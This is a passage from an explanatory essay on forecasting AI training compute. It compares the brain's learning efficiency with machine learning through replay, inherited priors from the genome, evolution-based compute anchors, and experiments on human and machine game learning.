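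Replay probably isn't spread evenly. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the hippocampus replays surprising or rewarding events more often, so the cortex doesn't have to learn about events in proportion to how often they happen. The middle column amounts to about 3,900 replays a night, covering 2.2 hours of experience. If they all came from the ten most important minutes of the day, the brain would go over those minutes 13 times. This could help explain how a person learns so much from one burn or one humiliation, but it doesn't explain well how a child learns a language from ordinary talk.

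### The computation is already in the baseline

The lifetime anchor includes nights, so its 1e24 FLOP already covers the spikes of replay. Replay helps explain sample efficiency, but a forecaster who multiplied that total by the number of replay passes would count replay twice.

However, a machine with the brain's learning rule would also have to use computation for repetition, and it might use more than the brain does. A network uses as many FLOP to train on an example again as it did the first time. In Giri's rats, the typical hippocampal neuron fired about 3.4 times as fast during ripples as it had in the maze, but the replay took a twentieth of the time, so replaying a second of experience took about a sixth as many spikes as living through it.

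Suppose the machine uses as much compute to repeat an experience as to process it the first time, but skips the rest of sleep. Waking hours account for two-thirds of the brain's total, or 6.7e23 FLOP. With 0.14 extra passes, the machine would use 7.6e23 FLOP and have an M of about 0.8. With 1.5 extra passes, it would use 1.7e24 FLOP and have an M of 1.7. The first M is below 1 only because the machine doesn't need whatever else sleep does for a brain. Replay is therefore not a good reason to change M by more than a factor of two in either direction, and leaving it unchanged is reasonable.

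### Machines that replay and imagine

DeepMind's early game-playing networks also used replay. They stored recent stretches of play in a memory buffer and trained on them in mixed order. This made much more use of each game and kept any one run of play from dominating what the network learned. Kumaran told Research & Development World that complementary learning systems theory had inspired parts of the design.

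Some newer systems also learn from events that never happened, as rats may do when they replay routes they have never taken. Such a system trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action, and then practises inside it. Knoche describes two examples. EfficientZero V2, published by Wang and co-workers in 2024, uses its world model to look ahead before each move, and reanalyses old games with its latest model to learn more from them. It learns each Atari video game from 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. Its average score across the games was 2.43 and its median 1.29, where 1 is human performance. It still does badly at games that require long exploration before any reward.

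Dreamer 4, a 2025 system by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game. It did much better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. With the player's key presses for only 100 of those hours, its world model learned most of what it could learn with key presses for all 2,500.

The M these scores imply depends on how much computation the imagining takes. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 7e18 FLOP in two hours of play, which would take the gaming card from Byrnes's estimate 20 hours at full speed. A hypothetical agent with ten million parameters, each used 100 times per step, would use about 7e17 FLOP in total if it went back to every real step 100 times and imagined 32 further steps each time. Its M would be 0.1, even though it imagines 3,200 steps for every real one, because its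 network is so small. A brain would use 9e21 FLOP to watch 2,500 hours of Minecraft, so Dreamer 4 could use much more computation before its M reached 1. Neither comparison counts the human player's years of learning before the game.

Simulated practice hasn't always let machines learn from as little real experience as people do. Waymo and Tesla both train their driving software inside learned world models, Waymo for billions of simulated miles, yet their cars have still needed far more real driving than a teenager does. Language models mostly practise tasks such as programming without a world model. One commenter on Knoche's post says this may be sensible, because running a program takes less computation and is more accurate than having a huge network predict the result.

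### Byrnes on replay as lost time

Byrnes objects to using such systems to explain human learning. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and Byrnes says he would still care about that number even if follow-up work showed that the system needed only 100 games with a real simulator and could have simulated the rest internally. He adds that people replaying yesterday's events aren't paying attention to what is in front of them, so in people replay takes the place of new data instead of adding to it.

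For M, he is right about the games, because imagined games take computation just as real ones do. His point about attention is weaker, because replay during sleep doesn't make anyone miss a lesson, and replay during a waking pause lasts a fraction of a second. But the low number of passes supports his broader conclusion. Another commenter asked whether people might gain a great deal of hidden practice from unconscious simulations that run orders of magnitude faster than real life. Byrnes finds this implausible. Ripples run about 20 times faster than real life, but they fill only a small part of the night, so the hidden practice comes to less than two extra lifetimes even on generous assumptions. Simulations elsewhere in the cortex, outside ripples, could add to that, but nobody has counted them.

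### The cost of adding one fact

People keep learning after they leave school, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. Its developer can still add new knowledge in several ways.

The quickest way to give a model new information is to put it in the prompt. Knoche notes that a model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use a new programming tool after reading its manual once. The prompt works rather like the hippocampus, since it stores specifics at once without changing the slow-learning weights. But nothing later trains the weights on that information, so the model needs the same text again next time.

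Fine-tuning, or further training on new material, changes the weights, so it risks the kind of damage that learning about penguins did to a network's knowledge of robins. A common precaution is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. This saves about a third of the arithmetic, because training doesn't compute a correction for each frozen weight, but the added weights can still disrupt old answers. Interleaving old text with the new protects those answers more reliably but takes more computation. The most thorough version is to train a new model on all the old and new text.

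The table gives estimates of the computation each method needs to learn a fact described in 100 tokens, using a model the size of GPT-3 for the machine methods. The machine estimates are based on the assumptions that fine-tuning takes ten passes and that protecting old knowledge takes 99 old tokens for every new one. The brain estimate is based on 33 seconds of reading and 100 replays of a tenth of a second each, which comes to about 4e16 FLOP if we count the whole brain's activity.

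| Method | FLOP | M for this fact |
|---|---|---|
| Put it in the prompt | 3.5e13 per use | 0.0008 per use |
| Fine-tune on the fact alone | 1e15 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tune with old text mixed in | 1e17 | 2.4 |
| Retrain from scratch for this fact only | 3e23 | 7 million |
| Retrain from scratch, cost shared among 30 million new facts | 1e16 | 0.2 |

The large differences come from how much old material the developer repeats and how many new facts share the computation. After about 3,000 uses, the prompt has taken as much computation as careful fine-tuning. All these figures grow with the size of the model, so at ten trillion parameters they would be 57 times higher, and careful fine-tuning would have an M of about 140. The weakest assumption is the 99 old tokens for each new one. In the bird network, three old examples for each new one were enough, and that ratio would cut the computation for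 careful fine-tuning 25-fold.

People and machines both need far more computation to learn a skill than a fact. A brain uses about 1.1e20 FLOP during thirty hours of driving lessons. Suppose a model of GPT-3's size learns an office skill from 1,000 practice tasks, with 1,000 attempts at each and 1,000 tokens per attempt. Writing the attempts and learning from them takes 1.4e21 FLOP, about 13 times as much as the driving lessons. Most of that computation comes from the number of attempts. Knoche expects that a model able to learn continually from few attempts would need a world model and a way to compress its prompts into its weights, and that it would use far more computation on each attempt than models do now.

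### Many copies with one set of weights

People can pass on knowledge only by teaching it, and every pupil has to learn it again. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model, compute weight changes from each copy's experience, and apply the average to all of them. This also provides some interleaving with no extra step. If one copy is fixing software while another drafts contracts and a third plans a delivery route, a single update contains lessons from all three.

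Pooling saves time more than computation. A thousand copies that each practise for an hour use as many FLOP as one copy that practises for a thousand hours. The thousand copies may learn less, because later lessons often depend on earlier ones, as algebra depends on arithmetic. Averaging more similar experiences also helps little once the average is accurate.

Machines save computation after training, because every copy has what any of them learned. On the figures above, carefully adding a fact to the weights takes 2.4 times the computation one person uses to learn it, so the machine uses less in total than the same number of people once three copies need the fact. For the office skill, the threshold is 14 copies, assuming one person's training takes as much computation as the driving lessons. Even retraining from scratch to add one fact would use less computation than people would at around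 seven million copies.

A forecaster shouldn't divide M by the number of copies, though, because the developer has to complete the whole first training run before there is anything to copy. The ease of copying should be included in the estimate of what happens after that, because it affects how quickly one trained model could do the work of millions of people.

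## Price what evolution supplies before and after birth

A developer can copy everything a trained model has learned, but a child inherits only its parents' genes. Those genes still give the child a head start, such as a readiness to notice faces and pick up a language. Lacking that head start raises a machine's M by an amount that depends on how much information a genome can hold and how much computation a developer needs to get something equivalent.

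### Six billion bits for 1e14 synapses

The human genome is a string of about 3 billion chemical letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) compares this with the information needed to list the brain's connections. Recording which of 1e11 neurons a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits, so listing 1e14 synapses would take 3.7e15 bits, even without recording how strong each synapse is. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, a mismatch Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

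The true mismatch is larger, because the genome also specifies the rest of the body. Cotra based her genome anchor on the full 750 megabytes and noted that a more careful estimate would account for what fraction concerns the brain.

Some animals have no such bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, wired in nearly the same way in every individual. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a table of all its possible connections would take at most 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million. The human genome is only about 30 times longer than the worm's. It is average for a mammal, and the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times longer than the human one. Zador takes this as a hint that a small genome may be an advantage, since evolution could have produced a longer one. The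 comparison also shows that a genome's length is a poor guide to how much it specifies about a brain.

### Behaviour that animals don't have to learn

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Spiders are born ready to hunt and colts can walk within hours of birth, which leaves too little experience for even an excellent learning algorithm to learn these skills. Some of his best evidence is that closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

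He also gives an evolutionary reason. Suppose one species has 98% of its adult ability at birth, and another has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If they end up equally able, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month. Learning is an advantage when the world varies too much for inherited behaviour to fit it. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit is.

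Many abilities combine innate structure with learning. Monkeys raised without ever seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but every monkey still has to learn which face belongs to which individual. Zador suggests that the brain's language areas work similarly, providing a structure that lets a child learn any language quickly.

His argument is weakest for the abilities that matter most to a forecast. He says himself that people spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, and natural selection never favoured skill at programming or accountancy. The fact that some animals burrow by instinct doesn't make an inborn ability to program more likely. If evolution helps with such skills, it probably does so by giving people general expectations about the world or a better way of learning.

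Zador also thinks the usual comparison between machines and animals is unfair. Training an artificial network from random weights has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning, so he says "supervised evolution" would describe it about as well as "supervised learning". This is a good reason not to attribute all of a high M to the machine's learning rule, though the training run still uses the same amount of computation.

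### Compressing a trained network into a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, a group that includes Zador, tested whether a small set of wiring rules could produce a network that works before it has any experience. They used two networks, a main one that performs the task and a much smaller "genomic" one that generates its weights:

1. Give every unit in the main network a label made of binary digits, like a set of molecular tags on the surface of a neuron.
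2. Train the main network on its task for a while.
3. Train the genomic network to predict the weight between any two units from their labels.
4. Replace the main network's weights with these predictions, and repeat from step 2.

The table shows how well the main network did at "birth", using only the weights that the genomic network had generated.

| Task | Weights in main network | Compression | Score at birth | Score after ordinary training |
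|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, an Atari video game | 3.3 million | About 3,500-fold | Close to the trained score | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained score | – |

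Random guessing would score 10% on either set of images. Even the best of these compression ratios is less than a hundredth of the 600,000 that the human brain would need if every connection were inborn. However, the smallest genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Labels for a thousand neurons need 10 binary digits each, and labels for 1e11 need 37. Very large networks could therefore be far more compressible if useful ones are regular enough, but these experiments can't show whether they are.

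What happened after birth matters more for M. On the photographs, the compressed networks started with a higher score but improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score by training. This kind of inheritance saves a fixed amount of learning and doesn't shorten the rest. If it replaced the first year of a 32-year education, it would save about 3% of the total.

Training was reduced more when the network moved to a new task. A network needed about 20 passes through the data to learn to read house numbers from scratch, but only about one if it started with weights trained on the photographs. Weights generated by the genomic network worked just as well, although that network had only 1/92 as many parameters. When the researchers carried over only the first layer, the generated weights did better, reaching 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes compared with 4.8 for the original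 weights.

Carrying over the wrong things slowed learning. With only the last two layers carried over, the network learned house numbers more slowly than it did from scratch, and a network compressed on digits was slower to learn to recognise clothes. Early layers detect features that most images share, while late layers are specific to the old categories. A small genome therefore seems most useful when it holds something general. In the simulated runner, for example, networks trained in the ordinary way often learned to tumble along or slide on their backs, but the compressed ones ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

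Finding a good genome took extra computation. For the digits, the main network trained on 10,000 images in each of 500 rounds. This amounted to 83 passes through the data, about four times as many as ordinary training needed. For the photographs, it made 5,000 passes. The method was much more efficient than natural selection could be, because it wrote what each network had learned directly into the next genome, which animals can't do.

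### What fits into 750 megabytes

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that the human genome is too small to store the results of pretraining. He is responding to the claim that children need little data because evolution did the pretraining. The genome holds 750 megabytes, while the largest language models take up terabytes. At four bits per weight, the genome could store 1.5 billion weights, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's, even if none of it were needed to build the body. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good hyperparameters and loss functions. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how far to move the weights at each step. A loss function measures the error that training tries to reduce.

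The capacity argument rules out inheriting a large store of facts, but a small amount of inherited information can still save a great deal of learning. Zador's example is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible under the rules of the game. The instruction fits in a sentence, but following it produces a network with a vast number of precisely set weights. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to the compressed code that an image-generating network turns into a picture. The code doesn't contain the picture itself, and changing one part of it usually produces a different picture rather than a broken one.

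Repetition also saves space in the genome. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) points out that once a genome can build a useful module, evolution can duplicate the module and put the copy to a new use. The cortex may have expanded this way during evolution. Neuroscientists have long suspected that it consists of many copies of one basic circuit, and Zador notes that the areas for sight and hearing have quite similar wiring.

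According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), the genome contains both innate expectations and the mechanisms people use to learn throughout life. This distinction helps answer another of Patel's objections. He says that even if pretraining on trillions of tokens makes up for evolution, it doesn't explain why a model needs so much data afterwards. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, while a pretrained model still needs examples from large numbers of experts. This is strong evidence that inborn expectations about the world aren't the whole explanation. But people may also inherit a better way of learning, which a model wouldn't acquire just by training on human writing.

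Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs Convergent Research, thinks the most important thing evolution found was a set of loss functions. In the subtitle of his December 2025 interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the brain's secret is "its reward functions, not its architecture". A simple reward could save data. Suppose an inborn circuit responds to two dark patches above a third and rewards a baby for looking at them. The circuit would take very little genetic information to specify, and the baby would spend thousands of hours watching faces, from which it could learn about speech and emotion. More abstract rewards, such as the pleasure of being respected, are harder to explain, because the genome would have to refer to something the brain has not yet learned to recognise.

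If Marblestone is right, M could be high for existing machines but much lower for machines with better rewards. Calculating an extra reward takes very little computation compared with running a large network, so these machines could learn more from each FLOP. Researchers would first have to discover what the rewards are, and nobody has measured how much learning they save a child.

### How growth limits a brain and may help it

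A genome can affect behaviour only by growing a brain. A growing nerve fibre finds its target partly by following molecular markers on the cells it passes. Evolution can change the wiring only by changing rules of growth like this one, while a programmer can set any weight directly. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) starts from the fact that growth involves chance, so one genome can produce many different wirings. An inborn ability has to work in nearly all of them, so it can't depend on exact weights.

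Shuvaev and colleagues note that simple activity-dependent rules can organise the wiring in parts of the visual cortex. This can begin before an animal sees anything, because waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open. So the genome in effect supplies training data as well as wiring.

Brain size is also limited because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. A human brain is only about a third of its adult size at birth. The drawbacks of a larger head weaken the argument that evolution favoured bigger brains over longer childhoods. If both had serious drawbacks, the brain's split between size and experience may be close to the best one, and a machine would have less to gain from changing it.

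Slow maturation hardly changes the lifetime anchor. If a child's brain worked at half speed for its first five years, the 32-year total would fall by 8%.

Experience reshapes a brain circuit easily during a critical period, but much less easily afterwards. A kitten with one eye covered for its first few months can remain almost blind in that eye for life, even though the eye is healthy. Machines don't have this handicap, since a developer can resume training any layer at any time. But stability in the brain's early areas may also help, because later areas can learn from signals whose meaning no longer changes. Freezing a trained network's early layers has a similar benefit.

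Infants also see poorly and remember little, and some psychologists think this makes learning easier by hiding details that a beginner can't yet use. In a 1993 simulation by Jeffrey Elman, a small network learned a made-up language with nested clauses only if it began with simple sentences or a short memory. But Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported in 1999 that similar networks did as well or better with the full language and full memory from the start. Because the evidence is divided, early limits are not a good reason to raise or lower M.

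### A synthetic head start for language models

Developers can also build useful expectations into a network before training it on any real data. The abstract patterns that Knoche mentioned as a way to save training text come from *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026). A cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, is a grid of cells that all update at once, each based on the current states of the cells around it. Lee and colleagues used 12-by-12 grids with ten possible states per cell, and gave each grid its own rule using a tiny neural network with random weights.

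They turned each grid's history into a sequence of tokens, one for every block of four cells, and trained a language model to predict the next token. Every sequence followed a different rule, so memorising old ones was little use, and the model had to work out each new rule from the sequence itself. After 164 million tokens, they replaced the layers that handle individual tokens and trained the model on ordinary text, mathematics or code.

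The head start lowered perplexity by 4–6% in the main comparisons. Models with it also reached an ordinary model's final score faster, even counting the time spent on the patterns, and the speedup grew from 1.3 times at 1.6 billion parameters to 1.6 times at 3 billion. For the larger model, which trained on 98 billion tokens, that saves about 37 billion tokens of text, or more than 200 for every token of patterns it trained on. Generating a token of patterns takes a few thousand FLOP, while training the model on it takes about 2e10.

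Models that began with 1.6 billion tokens of good educational writing ended up with higher perplexity, meaning worse predictions, than models that began with a tenth as many tokens of patterns. Lee and colleagues think the patterns teach a model to infer rules from context, while early training on text mostly teaches it common word combinations. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. For web text, keeping some of the other trained layers hurt performance, much as keeping the late layers did in the image experiments.

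Reasoning improved less consistently. With 32 attempts per problem, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a varied set of reasoning tasks with four attempts, it rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. Starting simple had no general advantage, since web text benefited most from the more complex patterns and code from patterns of medium complexity.

A speedup of 1.6 times would multiply M by about 0.6. This speedup is tiny compared with the thousandfold or greater difference in data between people and language models, and the largest model tested had only 3 billion parameters. But it shows how a small inheritance can be useful, because a program of only a few kilobytes generated the practice material that the network learned from.

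### The smaller of two costs

A developer whose machine lacks an evolved advantage can either train without it or look for a substitute first. Let p be how many times more computation a training run takes without the advantage, and let s be the computation needed to find a substitute, measured in training runs that have it. The factor by which the missing inheritance raises M is then

$$\text{charge} = \min(p,\; 1+s)$$

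Suppose an inherited way of learning cuts the computation needed for training by a factor of 1,000, and finding it takes as much computation as ten training runs that use it. The total to count is then 11 runs, ten for the search and one for the training. If the search took a billion runs, the developer would do better to train without the inherited method, and the total would be the equivalent of 1,000 runs. The search therefore determines the total only if it takes less computation than training without the method. Forecasters have proposed three ways to decide how much computation to count for what evolution supplies.

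### Charging nothing

The case for leaving evolution's computation out of the comparison is that a developer can copy the results of evolution without repeating it. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that in most species everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each small change that natural selection makes to the genome. Almost none of the computation in those lifetimes reached the next generation, so a developer doesn't have to repeat it.

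People also inherit culture. Quintin Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Language models learn directly from written culture. Its writers had human expectations and interests, so a model can pick up some of these from the text without extra computation.

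Developers can copy only what they understand. Convolutional networks successfully borrowed from the structure of the visual cortex, but engineers built them decades after physiologists had described it. Nobody has a comparable description of what a child's brain does when it learns to talk. Counting no computation for what evolution supplies is reasonable when estimating the lowest attainable M, but too optimistic for machines that have not yet copied the relevant parts.

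### Charging once for the search

A developer who can't copy an evolved advantage may have to find a substitute by trial and error. This can take little computation if small experiments are informative. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. A thousand experiments, each using a thousandth of the computation of a full training run, would together use as much as the full run, doubling the total. Pope doubts that all of OpenAI's tuning of GPT-4 used as much computation as one full run.

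Small experiments could miss some advantages, such as a reward that becomes useful only after a network has learned a lot. If the search needed a hundred full-sized runs, the total compute, including the final training run, could reach 101 times that of a single run. Cotra's genome anchor of 3e33 FLOP describes a search that uses much more compute, because it assumes that each test of a genome's worth of parameters takes about five years of simulated experience.

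Cotra was sceptical of this estimate because a brain-sized model with so few parameters would use each one millions of times per step, unlike any normal network. By the same reasoning, she calculated that a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain that could learn new video games as well as a person would take 2.7e23 FLOP, which cost just over $2 million in 2020. Nobody had built such a model, and she took this as evidence that the search is harder than the genome anchor assumes.

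A search also happens before the final training run, so a forecaster has to avoid counting it twice. When researchers discover a better loss function or a useful kind of synthetic data, the improvement is already in the forecast as algorithmic progress. A search that takes a lot of computation slows that progress and pushes back the forecast date, but it doesn't make the final run larger. Only steps that every run has to repeat, such as training on cellular automata, add to the final run's computation.

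### Charging for all of evolution

The evolution anchor charges for the computation in every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra estimated it from nematodes, a group of tiny worms, because they are so numerous that together they perform about as much computation as all of humanity. She assumed that about 1e21 such animals were alive at any moment, each performing 1e4 FLOP/s, for 1e16 seconds:

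$$10^{21} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{16}\ \text{s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The evolution estimate is the only one of the three based on a process known to have produced general intelligence from scratch. It also does not depend on researchers understanding the brain. Cotra treats it as close to an upper limit.

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected attempts to correct the figure:

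| Correction | Evolution anchor, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Cotra's original | 1e41 |
| Add a simulated world like Minecraft's, or a global weather model | 1e41 (the addition is at most about 4e29) |
| Simulate every relevant atom | 1e60 |
| Start from the energy Earth receives from the sun (Ege Erdil) | 1e45 |
| The same, at the energy efficiency of a human brain | 6e40 |
| The same, at the energy efficiency of a whole human body | 2e40 |
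| Allow for the possibility that evolution was lucky (Erdil) | 1e41 to 1e47 |

The correction for luck exists because people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, repeating evolution once would probably fail to produce it, and the expected computation would be a million times higher. Erdil also gives a reason to leave the figure uncorrected. If the abilities behind general intelligence all appeared within the last 10 million years, evolution may not have needed any rare accidents to produce them.

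The larger problem is that the total measures how much computation evolution used, not how valuable the result is. Dividing 1e41 FLOP by the genome's 6 billion bits gives nearly 2e31 FLOP per bit, while GPT-3's training used about 2e12 FLOP per parameter. Cotra argues that evolution wasted computation because wild population sizes depend on food supply rather than on how many animals an efficient search would need, and because reproduction is a very noisy measure of how well an animal's brain works. AlphaStar used less computation than all animals together perform in a second, so if machines needed as much computation as evolution to reach the same ability, it should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

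The evolution anchor can therefore serve as a loose upper limit but not as a central estimate. It would apply only if researchers could neither copy nor find a substitute for what evolution produced, and if training without it took 1e17 times as much computation as a human lifetime. Marius Hobbhahn, a critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt cite, would reduce its weight from Cotra's 10% to 3% because evolutionary search is inefficient.

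For current methods, a reasonable factor for what evolution supplies is between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 3. The lower limit applies if developers can copy what they need, and the upper limit applies if they must run about a hundred full-sized experiments. The central value corresponds to either a search that uses as much computation as about two training runs, or three missing advantages, each slightly smaller than the one Lee and colleagues found. This central value is a judgement, and the true value could be higher if the most important thing brains inherit is a way of learning that nobody has identified.

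Tripling M would delay a forecast built from general arguments by less than a year. Cotra's median of a thousand already includes a modest allowance for inborn expectations, so a forecaster who starts from it should add less. A multiplier calculated from a real training run needs no such addition, because that run began without what humans inherit.

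## Measure how much prior knowledge speeds human learning

An adult learning something new has, besides what they inherited, years of experience looking, moving, talking and being taught. A network with random weights has no such experience. If this earlier learning explains why people learn quickly, a forecaster has no reason to raise M, because the lifetime anchor's 1e24 FLOP already includes the computation the brain spent on it. If people instead learn quickly because the brain has a better way of learning, machines without it will need more data and probably more computation.

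### A video game without familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which a small figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it several times, hiding a different kind of cue each time but keeping the rules and the shortest route the same. A separate group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version, knowing only that they should finish as fast as possible.

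| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace all the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures (coins for monsters, fire for ladders) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As above the last row, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
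| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but with plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. The most general knowledge was the most useful, as players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were than when they couldn't tell what they were. Babies seem to have a rough idea of objects by two months and learn to recognise particular ones much later, so the cues that mattered most are ones people acquire very early or are born with.

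The 20-minute average is probably too low, because the people who gave up on that version would presumably have been among the slowest. So many quit that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The players who stayed still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a figure left.

Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a machine, using a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the learning programs of 2018. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with meaningless ones. A program that rewarded itself for encountering surprises needed about 4 million either way. Changing the pictures cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If hiding every cue slowed people as much in the small game as in the large one, they would need about 33,000 key presses, and the program would still need 120 times as many.

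By that rough calculation, visual cues account for one of the three orders of magnitude between people and the program. The other two could come from a better way of learning, or from knowledge the experiment left in place, such as the expectation that a game has a goal.

The program may well have used less computation, though. A brain performs about 6e16 FLOP in a minute. If a small network used 1e8 FLOP per key press, 4 million presses would take 4e14, less than a hundredth as much.

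Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another game, the researchers put a princess in plain view and hid other rewards around the screen. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that pressed keys at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### A program with human concepts

The opposite experiment gives a machine some of what people know. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, wrote a program called EMPA that starts with concepts such as objects, pushing, chasing, picking up and winning. It learns a new game by repeating three steps:

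1. Find two kinds of object that it has never seen touch, and plan a way to make them touch.
2. Work out which set of rules best explains everything that has happened so far.
3. Use those rules to simulate possible moves, and choose a series of moves that leads towards winning or towards the next informative collision.

With ten kinds of object, its concepts allow more than 3.6e37 different games, but picking out one of them takes only about 125 bits of information. A network that starts from pixels has to learn that objects exist before it can narrow down the rules.

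The team tested EMPA on 90 games, with 20 people playing each. Everyone saw plain coloured blocks, so the pictures gave no clues about the game. The researchers scored each player by multiplying the fraction of levels won by the number won per step. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the games, and better than it on about two-thirds. DDQN, a standard game-learning network, was more than 100 times worse than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times worse on 22. In one game, which involves pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, people and EMPA typically won all five levels within 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and did not win the other three within a million steps.

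EMPA had an advantage that no person has, because its concepts came from the language the games were written in. It also received a list of objects and their positions, not an image. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the method might not work as well in worlds that fit its concepts less neatly. Their step counts also leave out the moves EMPA simulated while planning, so the comparison gives no estimate of M.

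In the comments on Knoche's post about sample efficiency, readers disagreed about whether EMPA is relevant to the question. One objected that it isn't a deep learning system. Another replied that this is why it's relevant, because it shows that an ordinary, well-understood method of inference learns as fast as people do when it starts with good enough knowledge. That shows only that starting knowledge could explain human speed. Starting concepts also weren't enough by themselves. When the team replaced EMPA's planned exploration with mostly random moves, the system failed many of the games.

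### Pretrained models in unfamiliar games

Language models can now learn new games this quickly without hand-written concepts. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no instructions. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of legal actions, and must work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after launch, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), so the exact percentages may have changed.

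Astra's overall score was 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% when the software kept only the notes that Astra chose to carry forward. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had found an even larger effect in July. They made models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened, and plan inside it, much as EMPA does. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13% to 95% on the public games. (They reran the games that went badly and kept the better score, which gave the model some extra tries.)

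The models' weights stayed fixed throughout. They already contained enough knowledge for the models to learn the games at a human pace once they had a good procedure for forming and testing ideas. Neither result required a new rule for changing connections. But the knowledge came from pretraining on far more text than anyone could read, and a forecaster has to include the computation used for pretraining in M, just as the lifetime anchor includes childhood.

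### Count the data on both sides

How much more data a model gets than a person depends on what counts as data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, which gives 200 million tokens by adulthood. The largest text collections used to train openly released models now hold about 40 trillion tokens. A child has heard or read about 100 million words by age twelve, so a model trained on one of these collections gets about 400,000 times as much language as the child.

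Children also take in data through their eyes. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in a 2024 lecture that the two optic nerves together have 2 million fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second. Over the first four years of life, that comes to about 1.15 million gigabytes, 57 times as much data as 10 trillion tokens.

Knoche extends the estimate to age twelve and corrects it. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas published by Koch and co-workers in 2006 suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so Knoche counts the second eye as adding only a fifth more information. For text, a computer stores a token in about 16 bits, but much of any text is predictable, and good compression would leave about 4.

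| What to count | Child by age 12 | Text collection | Text relative to the child's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 1e8 words | 4e13 tokens | 400,000 times as much |
| LeCun's visual rate, 10 trillion tokens | 2.8e16 bits | 1.6e14 bits | 1/170 |
| LeCun's visual rate, 40 trillion tokens | 2.8e16 bits | 6.4e14 bits | 1/43 |
| Measured retinal rate, text as stored | 2.4e15 bits | 6.4e14 bits | 1/4 |
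| Measured retinal rate, text compressed | 2.4e15 bits | 1.6e14 bits | 1/15 |

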